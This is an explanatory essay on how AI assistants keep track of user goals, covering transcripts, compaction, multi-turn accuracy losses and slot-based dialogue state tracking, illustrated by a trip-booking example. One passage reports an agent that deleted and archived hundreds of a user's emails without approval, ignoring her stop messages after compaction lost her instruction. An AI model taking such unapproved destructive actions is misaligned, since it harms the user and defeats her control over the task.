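# Structured goals and replanning in AI assistants

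## How an assistant keeps track of what it was asked to do

An AI assistant that books travel, sorts email or edits code is an ordinary program built around a large language model. The model produces text, and the program turns some of it into actions, such as a search or a payment, and feeds the results back to the model. A sizable job takes many such steps, and at each one the assistant needs to know what the user wants. Most assistants have the model reread the whole conversation each time. An assistant can instead store the user's goal outside the conversation as structured data, with named fields, limits and a test for when the job is done, and revise its plans against that record when something goes wrong.

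Suppose a user, Ana, asks an assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. She wants to arrive by 18:00 on 11 May, return on 13 May, spend at most €900 in total, and stay in a hotel within walking distance of the venue. Later she moves the arrival to 10 May. The assistant books a hotel for three nights at €100 a night. Then the €420 round-trip flight it had chosen sells out. How well the assistant can replan depends on what information about Ana's wishes it still has access to, and in what form.

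### The transcript

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, calls the interface stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. The guide adds that developers can write earlier replies by hand instead of using Claude's own. The model will continue from them because the request contains its only record of the conversation.

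The transcript is the full sequence of messages, actions and results that the program gives back to the model at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the transcript grows in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a list of items, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the request and the result to the list, and sends the longer list back. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the user gets a message. It stops when the model returns a message instead of a tool request, without any check against what the user asked for.

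Resending everything is expensive because the total number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds about *k* tokens, the *n*th call carries *nk* of them, and a job of *n* steps sends *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each would mean sending about five million tokens for 100,000 tokens of content. Providers reduce the computation with prompt caching, which reuses work from the previous call. Bolin explains that this makes the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The cache works only when the new request begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so Codex avoids changing earlier items where it can. When the working directory changes mid-session, for example, Codex appends a message with the new directory and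 leaves the old message in place.

That is sensible engineering, but it creates a problem for someone in Ana's position. Because the transcript only grows, 11 May stays where she first wrote it and 10 May appears further down. At every later step, the model has to infer again which date applies.

Providers have begun to store conversations on their own servers. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a conversation for at most an hour after its last use, and OpenAI offers conversation objects that persist across sessions and devices. The program then doesn't have to resend the conversation, but the model still has to process it, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as input.

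### When the context window fills

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that a single request can involve, including the input, the output and any reasoning the model generates before it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists it as one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for some older ones. Ana's trip would hardly fill that, but an agent that works for hours on software or reads through a large inbox might. Even before the limit is reached, accuracy and recall decline as the text gets longer, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot.

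The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces an old part of the transcript with a summary. Most coding agents trigger it when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The program asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the old transcript, and starts a new one from the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. The default summary prompt in Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, specifies an overview of the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve.

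Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a variant that keeps the last few turns word for word. Anthropic also lets developers write their own summary prompt for cases where the default one drops something that a later turn needs. OpenAI returns the compacted conversation as an encrypted item, so people cannot check whether the €900 is still in it.

Once compaction drops information, the model doesn't see it again for the rest of the session. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the agent can then make decisions that contradict the original conversation. It is also hard to predict what will be dropped. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summaries become less stable in both length and content as the conversation grows. A long job may also need several rounds of compaction, with later rounds summarising earlier summaries.

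In a well-known case from February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent deleted and archived hundreds of emails without asking, while she typed messages telling it to stop. By her account in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, and the summary had left out her instruction. The agent said afterwards that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but this is weak evidence because Yue had just restated the rule in her question. Her explanation is at least plausible. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar inbox in *Lost in Context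 Compaction*, their agent made unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it.

The agent in Yue's inbox was still cleaning up email, as she had asked, but it had lost the condition she had put on the task.

### Four things in one list

A transcript holds at least four kinds of information about a task: the user's goal, the constraints, the assistant's plan, and the state of the world. The goal is the outcome the user wants. Constraints are conditions that must hold however the assistant reaches that outcome. The plan consists of the sub-tasks the assistant has chosen as a way to reach it. The state of the world includes, when booking a trip for example, which flights exist, what they cost, and what the assistant has already bought.

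Wang and colleagues offer a test for telling a constraint from a goal. If a constraint is removed, the main task remains and only the range of acceptable ways to do it changes. Without the €900 limit, the assistant would still have to arrange a trip to Lisbon, but it could choose more expensive flights. Some cases are ambiguous, as a hotel near the venue could be either a limit on the trip or part of what Ana wants from it, but the test is still useful in clearer cases.

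The four also differ in who may change them. Only Ana can change the goal or the constraints. The assistant can change its plan at any time, provided the new one still serves her. The world can change without either of them acting, and the assistant can only check it again. If the flight sells out, the plan no longer works, but Ana still wants the same thing. Moving her arrival to 10 May changes the goal and leaves the available seats as they were. An assistant that confuses the two events may treat a sold-out flight as a reason to move Ana's dates.

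Here is her case as a transcript, with each entry reduced to its gist.

| Entry | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Ana's first message | Goal: the Lisbon conference, arriving by 18:00 on 11 May, returning on 13 May. Constraints: at most €900 in all, hotel within walking distance of the venue |
| Results of a search | World: flights and hotels for an arrival on 11 May |
| Ana's second message | Goal: arrival moves to 10 May |
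| Results of a new search | World: a flight at €420, a suitable hotel at €100 a night |
| The assistant's working notes | Plan: book the hotel, then buy the flight |
| Hotel booking and confirmation | World: three nights from 10 May, €300 |
| Attempt to buy the flight | World: sold out |

The labels in the right-hand column are for the reader and don't appear in a real transcript. In Codex, each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant), but the role determines how much weight the message should have, not whether it is a request or a statement of fact. Bolin's account shows that Codex sends its description of the working directory under the role "user", the same role it gives the person's request.

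So the model has to interpret the list itself, and do it again at every step. To find that the next flight may cost up to €600, it has to subtract the €300 in the sixth entry from the €900 in the first, and ignore the €420 that the assistant planned to spend but never did. To work out when Ana must be in Lisbon, it has to combine the date in her second message with the hour in her first. Capable models do this easily with seven entries, but it gets harder when there are hundreds and most of them are search results.

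The mixture matters more after compaction, because summaries drop some kinds of information more often than others. Salle and colleagues found that, in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to change about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can recover much of what it was asked to build from its own files, while a prohibition exists only in the conversation. Similarly, the assistant can check Ana's booking with the hotel if a summary omits it, but it has no other source for the €900.

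Developers already work around this problem. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to move any rule that must survive compaction out of the conversation and into a particular file at the top level of the project. A goal record extends this practice.

### The same trip as a goal record

A goal record holds the user's goal as structured data outside the transcript, together with its constraints and its test for completion. Ana's might look like this after her second message:

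```
goal:         attend the conference in Lisbon
arrive:       10 May, by 18:00
return:       13 May
constraints:  total cost at most €900
              hotel within walking distance of the venue
done when:    airline and hotel both confirm bookings
              that satisfy every line above
```

There is one arrival date here, because the new value has replaced the old one. The last entry is a completion condition, a statement of what must be true, and of how the assistant checks it, before the goal counts as reached. It gives the loop a stopping rule that refers to the airline and the hotel instead of to the model's own closing message. The flight at €420 appears nowhere, since Ana never asked for that flight; it was the assistant's idea of how to get her there. What the assistant has done so far, and how the world now stands, goes into a separate structure, the execution state:

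```
hotel:    booked, 10 to 13 May, €300
flight:   none; the €420 flight has sold out
spent:    €300
```

Once the data has this form, ordinary code can do part of the work. It can subtract 300 from 900 and reject a €650 flight, even if the model gives persuasive reasons for buying it. Aalto University's *Conversations, State, and Structured Outputs*, a course for programmers, divides the work similarly. The prompt asks the model for named fields, and the surrounding program checks that they are present before using them. This check can confirm that the record contains an arrival date, but not that it is the date Ana meant.

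Products have moved some way in this direction. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes a Codex mode in which a persistent goal is both the opening instruction and the criterion for when the task is finished, though the goal is still free text.

Anyone who builds an assistant around a record has to decide what goes into it. Ana's record fits in a few lines because a trip has obvious parts, such as dates, a price, and a place to sleep. It isn't obvious how to divide a request like "Make the website faster without breaking anything" into fields, and a record with too few fields omits details that the assistant would have found by rereading the conversation.

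When a step fails, the assistant must also decide what to do next. With the flight gone and €600 left, it could retry the purchase, look for another flight and keep the hotel, or discard the whole plan and start over. The record rules out some options, such as a flight that lands on 11 May, but it doesn't determine which of the others to choose.

The hardest problem is keeping the record true to what Ana wants. She asked to arrive by 18:00 on 11 May, then moved the arrival to 10 May without mentioning the hour. The record's second line keeps 18:00, which may be right. But perhaps the hour mattered only because of something on the evening of the 11th, and she would happily land at 22:00 on the 10th to save €150. Anyone who reads both messages in the transcript can see this doubt, but the record shows 18:00 on 10 May as a firm requirement, which she never stated.

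## How a user's goal gets lost in the conversation

Ana's exchange with the assistant is too short to trigger compaction, so all her messages are still in the transcript. Even so, the assistant may not do what she asked. Language models often fail at a request spread over several short messages, although they handle the same request well when it comes in one. Two messages are enough to cause this failure, whereas goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its goal over a long task.

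### A request in pieces

Most later work reuses an experiment from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft's code page for the project, *Lost in Conversation*, lists a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

The researchers took instructions from existing tests of language models and split each one into pieces, which they call shards. In one school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will need to get to 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then adds, one message at a time, that Jay is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

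Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It has all the pieces from the start, and after each reply it chooses the piece that fits best, rewords it slightly and sends it. The testing program checks each of the assistant's replies for an answer and marks any it finds. The conversation ends when the assistant gets the answer right or the pieces run out. This scoring favours the conversation over the single-message version, because a task in five pieces gives the assistant up to five attempts and counts the best one, while a single message allows only one attempt.

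The team tested 15 models on 600 instructions of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, table captions and summaries. They ran each test ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Performance fell from about 90 per cent to 65 per cent when the request came in pieces.

The paper's other headline figure is an average loss of 39 per cent. This differs from the 28 per cent loss in going from 90 to 65 because it averages proportional losses, some of them very steep, over models and tasks. On calls to software tools, the task closest to booking a trip, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3.

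The rewording explains little of the drop in performance. When the researchers put all the reworded pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance. So the pieces contain what the model needs, and the damage comes from spreading them over several messages. How finely the user splits the request hardly matters. In a smaller test with 31 instructions and two models, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

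### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times, which let them split the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score, which represents a good run, and its unreliability as the gap between that score and the 10th percentile, which represents a bad one. Spreading the instruction over several messages instead of one lowered aptitude by 16 per cent and raised unreliability by 112 per cent. On average, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The researchers conclude that models in conversation lose a little aptitude but mainly become less reliable.

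This conclusion depends a good deal on the definitions. Four of the six tasks have answers that are right or wrong, so each run scores 0 or 100. A model that solves such a task in nine runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100. If it solves the task in only five, its aptitude is still 100, and the entire drop in performance counts as unreliability. The result shows that models can still do these tasks in conversation some of the time, but Ana is booking one trip and gets only one run, which may fail.

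Laban and colleagues trace the failures to several behaviors. Models give complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on those answers even after the user has supplied the missing facts. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and write long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the test wrote replies that were a third longer, which may be why they did no better than the rest.

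Simple fixes did little. Setting the randomness of text generation to zero still left an unreliability of about 30 points. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), adds that warning the model to expect an incomplete request raised scores by about 1 per cent. The paper advises users to abandon a conversation that has gone wrong and start a new one with all the requirements in one message.

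There is some evidence of the same habits outside the laboratory. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examines 150 real conversations with chatbots and finds that in about 14 per cent of turns the model relies too heavily on its own earlier replies, a problem called "context pollution". In one conversation, the user moved a story to a new location and the model confused it with the old one. The 14 per cent is a rough figure because another language model classified the turns, and people checked only part of its work.

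### Newer models

The models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team has since repeated it on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 per cent, down from 39. The biggest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent. Laban suspected that users who change their minds would see worse results.

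Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, using 414 tasks adapted from Laban's set. They counted only the final answer, which removed the advantage of repeated attempts. Across eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent when the request came in one message to 55.4 per cent when it came in pieces. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for four of the newer models, with the single-message score before the arrow.

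| Model | Code | Database queries | Tool calls | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 | 97 → 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 |

The problem has nearly disappeared in code. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be due to recent work on coding assistants, which people use conversationally. The other columns are similar to those of 2025.

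I would be careful with the database column, though, because five of the eight models scored between 42 and 43 per cent, including two open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. When models of such different strength score nearly the same, part of the loss may come from how the test poses or marks those tasks.

Ana changed her mind when she moved her arrival to 10 May. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by comparing several versions of each conversation. In one example, the user wants the price of 4 bags, suggests 2 instead, and then either accepts or withdraws the change. In another version, the user only clarifies the original number. Average accuracy was 55.4 per cent without an interruption, 51.0 after a clarification, 49.9 after an accepted change and 47.4 after a withdrawn one. Most of the drop after an accepted change therefore comes from the extra conversation.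 But changes also lowered accuracy when the whole exchange fitted into a single message, by 5.7 points if accepted and 7.5 if withdrawn. Many of the new errors contained the rejected or outdated value, as if mentioning a requirement were enough to make it apply.

Models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most one point in any of the four areas when the user accepted a change. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99 per cent to 44 per cent on code when the user renamed the function it was writing.

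The loss is smaller in some other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) split up factual questions for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Answer quality fell by 11.7 per cent on average when the search used everything the user had said so far, and unreliability rose by 47 per cent. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions instead of simulated ones, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this comparison is weaker than one that holds the task fixed.

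### Is the request unclear?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the loss is real but attribute it instead to a mismatch between how people express themselves and how the model interprets them. Laban's simulated users never object when the assistant assumes something wrong. They just send the next piece. Suppose the assistant proposes a flight on the wrong day and Ana replies, "The hotel should be near the venue." The model may take this to mean that the flight is fine. On this view, guessing early is a reasonable habit for a model trained to be helpful.

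They put the argument in terms of probabilities. Let *C* be the conversation, *I* a possible intention of the user and *R* a response. Then

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*),

where the sum runs over all possible intentions. *P*(*R* | *I*) describes how the model carries out a clear request, and *P*(*I* | *C*) how it works out which request the user is making. If a model carries out 95 per cent of clear requests correctly but identifies the right request only half the time, it will succeed in about 48 per cent of cases, assuming that a wrong reading never produces the right answer. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't fix this, because what the user left out is simply absent from the conversation. The model falls back on what an average user would want.

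The proposed remedy is a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derives by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. Five examples per task were enough to derive the rules. Under one rule, the mediator collects facts and numbers only from the user's messages and ignores the assistant's replies.

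GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 per cent with complete requests, 48.5 with requests split into pieces and 72.6 with the mediator. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.9, 53.6 and 73.9, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored 94.7, 60.8 and 81.9. The mediator recovered between 55 and 62 per cent of the loss caused by splitting the requests. GPT-4o-mini scored only 54.7 with an ordinary summary of the conversation, and 56.5 with a memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user.

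### Telling the two accounts apart

The mediator's success is consistent with both explanations, because the mediator clarifies the request and also keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier answers. Other experiments distinguish better between the two.

Laban and colleagues tested whether restating a request fixes a failed conversation. At the end, the user said that the answers so far were wrong and listed every requirement again. If the trouble was an unclear request or a missing correction, the model should then do about as well as if it had received the list at the start, but it should do worse if its earlier answers were holding it back. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the list came in a fresh conversation. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50.4 to 66.5, compared with 84.4 in a fresh conversation. Restating the request closed about half the gap, and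 the rest seems to come from the earlier conversation.

Another test is to delete the assistant's replies and keep the user's messages, which remain just as fragmentary. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which this recovered much of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues could answer that the model can no longer mistake the user's silence for approval once its earlier proposal is gone. Even so, the result indicates that the confusion comes from the model's own text.

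The claim that training can't help looks weakest. Chen and colleagues trained models to answer a full dialogue as an unchanged copy answered the complete request, and accuracy rose by an average of 10.8 points across four models. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a compact running memory, which also reduced the loss considerably. Neither method used information about the individual user. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99 per cent on code whether or not the request was split, which also counts against the claim because its simulated user didn't correct wrong assumptions either.

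Evidence from real users supports Liu and colleagues' point about the simulated users. *PersonaForge* (2026) finds that real users explicitly point out errors in 38.7 per cent of longer sessions with AI agents. Real users also repeat themselves, and a third of their messages contain nothing new in the conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses for comparison. Both habits should help the model, so the tests may exaggerate the loss. Laban and colleagues expect the tests to understate the loss, because real users may never supply all the information or may misunderstand the assistant.

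On balance, the evidence favours Laban's explanation for these tests, in which all the necessary facts are present by the last message. The argument about missing information applies better to what Ana never said, such as whether 18:00 still matters on 10 May. The assistant can't learn that by rereading the conversation, so it would have to ask her.

### What the model retains

These experiments all look only at the model's inputs and outputs. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) examines the internal workings of eight models from four families, ranging from about 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. It uses MultiWOZ and SGD, two public collections of dialogues about services such as hotels and trains. Annotators have marked each dialogue's slots, named fields that each take one value, such as an arrival date. The model's task is to turn the conversation so far into a database query.

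Dokme and Heck trained simple classifiers to predict facts about the dialogue from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each position in the text. If a classifier succeeds, the information is present at that position in an accessible form. They compared the position just before the model writes its query with the positions where the user had stated each value.

Just before the query, the classifiers were quite good at detecting which slots the user had filled. Their F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were between .752 and .808 on MultiWOZ. They identified the values with an accuracy of .961 to .993 at the place where the user had stated them, but only .182 to .313 three turns later, just before the query. Accuracy rose again to between .618 and .942 when the researchers supplied the name of the slot. The model seems to have an outline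 of the request ready when it acts, and to look up each value as it needs it.

That arrangement causes trouble when the user changes a value. In models of this type, later text can't alter what the model has computed at an earlier position, so the old value stays where it was. Across 304 such changes in SGD, the classifiers could still identify the old value at its original mention with an accuracy of .868 to .898, and the new one at its own mention with .885 to .941. But just before the query, they could barely tell which value was current, with an accuracy of .477 to .576, where guessing would give .5.

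The larger models evidently use information that the classifiers missed. Dokme and Heck also gave the models pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue about which value applied, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right value both times. The weakest model got 2.7 per cent of pairs right and the strongest, Llama-70B, got 72.1 per cent.

To test whether old mentions affect behaviour, the researchers hid parts of the text from the model. In the turn where the user changed a value, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. By then, a model may also be using later repetitions of the new value, which the experiment did not hide. A more direct test looked at cases where a model had put an outdated value into its query. Hiding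 the old mention corrected 17 of 28 of these errors (61 per cent) in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 (39 per cent) in Llama-8B, while hiding unrelated text corrected 7 to 11 per cent.

### Where a query goes wrong

Models also leave requirements out of their queries altogether. Dokme and Heck sort these omissions by what their measurements reveal just before the query:

- In a structure failure, the classifier finds no sign that the slot is in use.
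- In a binding failure, the slot is in use, but the model favours a wrong value for it.
- In a deployment failure, the slot is in use and the model doesn't favour a wrong value, yet the requirement still doesn't appear in the query.

Qwen-7B left out 687 requirements, of which 230 were structure failures, 38 were binding failures and 197 were deployment failures. The remaining 222 didn't clearly fit any of these three categories, so the categories are far from complete.

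The type of failure predicts what will help. When the researchers added the name of the missing slot to the query and let Qwen-7B fill in the value, it corrected 93 per cent of the deployment failures, 48 per cent of the structure failures and 13 per cent of the binding failures. A reminder to include a date works well if the model already favours the right date, but does little if the model is about to write the old one.

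### Editing the query or rebuilding the state

Dokme and Heck built a controller that starts with the model's own query and edits it only where there is good reason to. They did not use the obvious remedy, which is to have a program write out the full dialogue state (all the slots and values that express what the user has asked for so far) and build each query from that.

For each slot, a classifier estimates the probability *p* that the slot is in use. If *p* is above .70 and the slot is missing from the query, the controller proposes adding it. If *p* is below .50 and the slot is present, the controller proposes removing it. Between those thresholds, it leaves the slot as the model wrote it. The value of an added slot comes from the user's latest explicit statement of it. The controller replaces an existing value only if the user has since given a different one in words that signal a change.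 It does not remove a requirement that the user's words still support, and it discards any edit that would produce an invalid query.

The researchers tested this on five models with 1,000 simulated users each. They compared it with two ways of rebuilding the full state before each query: prompting the same model to write out the state, and using T5, a small language model trained to do this.

| Method | Exactly correct queries | Tasks completed | Correct queries left correct |
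|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | .318 | .272 | 1.000 |
| Full state by prompting, with ten examples | .393 | .363 | .523 |
| Full state from the trained T5 model | .549 | .372 | .654 |
| Controller | .621 | .371 | .965 |

Dokme and Heck prefer the controller mainly because of the results in the last column. A method that rebuilds the whole state can get any part of it wrong, and prompting spoiled almost half of the queries that the model had already got right. The T5 version made about nine times as many harmful changes as the controller. The controller is also faster, adding 5 to 7 milliseconds to each decision on the two models they timed, while prompting for the full state takes about a second.

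Despite this advantage, the controller and the T5 model complete tasks at the same rate. Even when the researchers built the queries from the annotated state itself, and 98 per cent were exactly right, the completion rate was only .423. The controller restored 13 per cent of requirements lost to binding failures, compared with 83 per cent of those lost to deployment failures. It also needs access to the model's activations and a list of slots known in advance, so it wouldn't suit a developer who rents a closed model or a user with an unusual request.

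These results also aren't evidence against goal records in general. Both alternatives worked out the state again before every query, so they could make a new mistake each time. A program that stores Ana's arrival date and changes it only when she does would avoid that risk, but a mistake in the stored date would persist.

### Ana's two dates

The €420 flight sells out some time after Ana changed her arrival date, so the assistant has to search again. If its model behaves like the ones Dokme and Heck studied, it will have registered that she gave an arrival date. Both 11 May and 10 May will still be available to it in her messages, and the older date may have regained some of its influence.

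The new search could then go wrong in several ways. The assistant might leave out the arrival date because nothing in its current state marks it as a requirement, or leave it out despite favouring the right day. It might also search for 11 May. The transcript already contains a list of flights for that day from the assistant's first search. This mistake would be easy to miss because the results would look normal and might include a cheap flight.

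A controller like Dokme and Heck's could detect the wrong date if Ana had written something like "make it the 10th instead", because it looks for wording that signals a change and ignores the old search results. It would also keep the 18:00 limit, which she stated once and never withdrew. A goal record gives the same answers more simply, because 11 May is no longer in it. But if the model writes the search itself and its input includes the transcript as well as the record, it can still use the old date from her first message.

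## Goals as slots and values

The record of Ana's trip follows the design of GUS, a program presented in 1977 by Daniel Bobrow and colleagues that planned simple trips by air in conversation with a client. GUS kept the client's request in a frame, which *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as a structure that represents the details of the user's task. A frame is a collection of slots, each with a type that limits its values. A flight frame, for example, has cities for the origin and destination, and dates and times for departure and arrival. Each slot also has a question, such as "What day would you like to arrive?" The simplest programs of this kind ask about one empty slot after another until the frame is full, then search a database and report the result.

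Besides filling in a form, GUS could handle a time limit and a reference to an earlier offer. In a transcript that *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* reprints, the client says he must be in San Diego before 10 am. GUS offers a flight that arrives at 9.15, he asks about the next one, and then he takes "the first one". Developers could also attach rules to slots. Once the client had named a destination, a rule could enter the same city in the frame for a hotel booking. Frames remained the dominant industrial design for more than 30 years, and Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant all used versions of this design.

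### Ana's record, message by message

A program built on frames has to work out which frame a message concerns and which slots it fills. It then has to combine the new values with everything the user said before, a job called dialogue state tracking.

Ana's first message sets out the trip and her second moves the arrival to 10 May. Suppose the assistant then asks which airline she prefers, and she replies that she doesn't care. The state after each message would be:

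| Slot | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Arrival date | 11 May | 10 May | 10 May |
| Latest arrival time | 18:00 | 18:00 | 18:00 |
| Return date | 13 May | 13 May | 13 May |
| Maximum total cost | €900 | €900 | €900 |
| Hotel location | near venue | near venue | near venue |
| Airline | empty | empty | don't care |

The second message changes only one slot, but the tracker has to identify which. If Ana writes "make it the 10th instead", she doesn't give the month or say that she means the arrival date, so the tracker has to infer both from what she said before.

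"Don't care" is a slot value, distinct from an empty slot, and both MultiWOZ and SGD, the two datasets from the previous section, include it. If the airline slot is empty, the assistant may still need to ask, but if it holds "don't care", the assistant should stop asking and search all airlines. If the tracker records one as the other, the assistant will either repeat the question or assume that Ana has no preference about things she hasn't mentioned yet.

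The table also leaves out a dependency. If the program keeps a separate frame for the hotel, that frame has its own check-in date, which a rule may have copied from the arrival date after the first message. The rule then has to run again after the second message, or Ana will arrive a night before her hotel booking starts. But the rule shouldn't run again if she has chosen a different check-in date herself.

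### Rewriting the state or editing it

After every message, a tracker can either rebuild the whole state from the conversation or keep the stored state and produce only the changes. For Ana's second message, the first kind writes out all seven slots and the second writes one.

Rewriting can introduce errors into what was already right, as Dokme and Heck found. One common error is dropping something the user said earlier. Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking*, gave small open models the conversation so far and asked for the accumulated state. OLMo-7B found 78.3 per cent of the correct values when the program supplied the name of each slot, but only 53.3 per cent when the model had to write the names as well. The share of its answers that were correct hardly changed (67.8 and 69.2 per cent), so the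 model was mostly leaving slots out. However, a tracker that drops the €900 limit after one message may find it again after the next.

A tracker that edits the existing record can miss a change, such as the move to 10 May. It can also apply the change to the wrong slot, or to the wrong trip if the user is planning two. These mistakes stay in the record until someone notices them.

Suppose a record has ten slots and either method gets each slot right 98 per cent of the time, independently. Rewriting the record gets all ten slots right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, and so does an editor that writes each slot once. After Ana checks the record and corrects any mistakes, an edited record stays correct unless a later edit damages it, while rewriting the record after her next message brings another 18 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The real figure may be lower, because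 a model that reads nearly the same conversation twice tends to give the same answers.

### Joint goal accuracy

The same calculation explains the usual measure of dialogue state tracking, joint goal accuracy. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) defines this as the share of user turns after which every slot and value exactly matches the correct state, so a turn with nine correct slots out of ten counts as a failure.

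Joint goal accuracy also falls sharply when an error persists. If a tracker missed Ana's change of date and made no other mistake, two of the 21 entries in the table above would be wrong, and about 90 per cent would be right. But only the state after the first message would be completely correct, so joint goal accuracy would be 33 per cent.

This strictness makes sense for a booking, because one wrong date can ruin a trip. But the measure treats all slots alike, so forgetting that Ana doesn't care about the airline lowers the score as much as sending her on the wrong day. An assistant also scores no better for recognising which value is doubtful, even though it could then ask about that value before paying.

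### The datasets

Most published scores come from *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people. One crowd worker played a user with an assigned goal, and another played the system. The conversations concern services in Cambridge, and many cover several services. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the dataset has 30 combinations of service and slot, with more than 4,500 possible values, while earlier datasets had fewer than ten slots.

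Google researchers built SGD, the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, using a schema for each service that lists its slots and what users can do with it. According to *Where is the context?* (2020), the schema fixes what happens in each turn, and crowd workers then put it into natural language. The schema also describes each slot in words, so a tracker can use these descriptions to try to fill in the slots of a service that wasn't in its training data.

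### How accurate trackers are

Around 2019, a neural tracker called TRADE reached a joint goal accuracy of 48.6 per cent on MultiWOZ. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, report 65.2 per cent on version 2.2 of the dataset. Their system uses small trained models to identify the relevant slots and a language model to fill in the values. The best result they list for a language model doing both tasks is 38.4 per cent. If each state had ten independent slots, these two scores would correspond to about 96 and 91 per cent accuracy per slot, so a small difference in accuracy per slot can produce a large difference in joint goal accuracy.

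*Beyond More Context* (Lin, 2025) reports very different results. A model labelled ChatGPT-4o scores 64.3 per cent on MultiWOZ 2.0, 83.2 on version 2.4 and 84.8 on SGD. These figures need some caution because they come from a single-author preprint, but part of the conflict comes from the dataset itself. D3ST, a tracker that appears in both papers, scores 58.6 per cent on version 2.0, 58.7 on version 2.2 and 75.9 on version 2.4. Version 2.4 corrected label errors in the test conversations, so a tracker that scored 59 per cent on the older versions was often right when the label was wrong.

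These scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. The language models in GEM are Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much older. The scores do show that a model that converses well may not keep an accurate record, and that small trained trackers were still competitive with much larger models.

### Genie Worksheets

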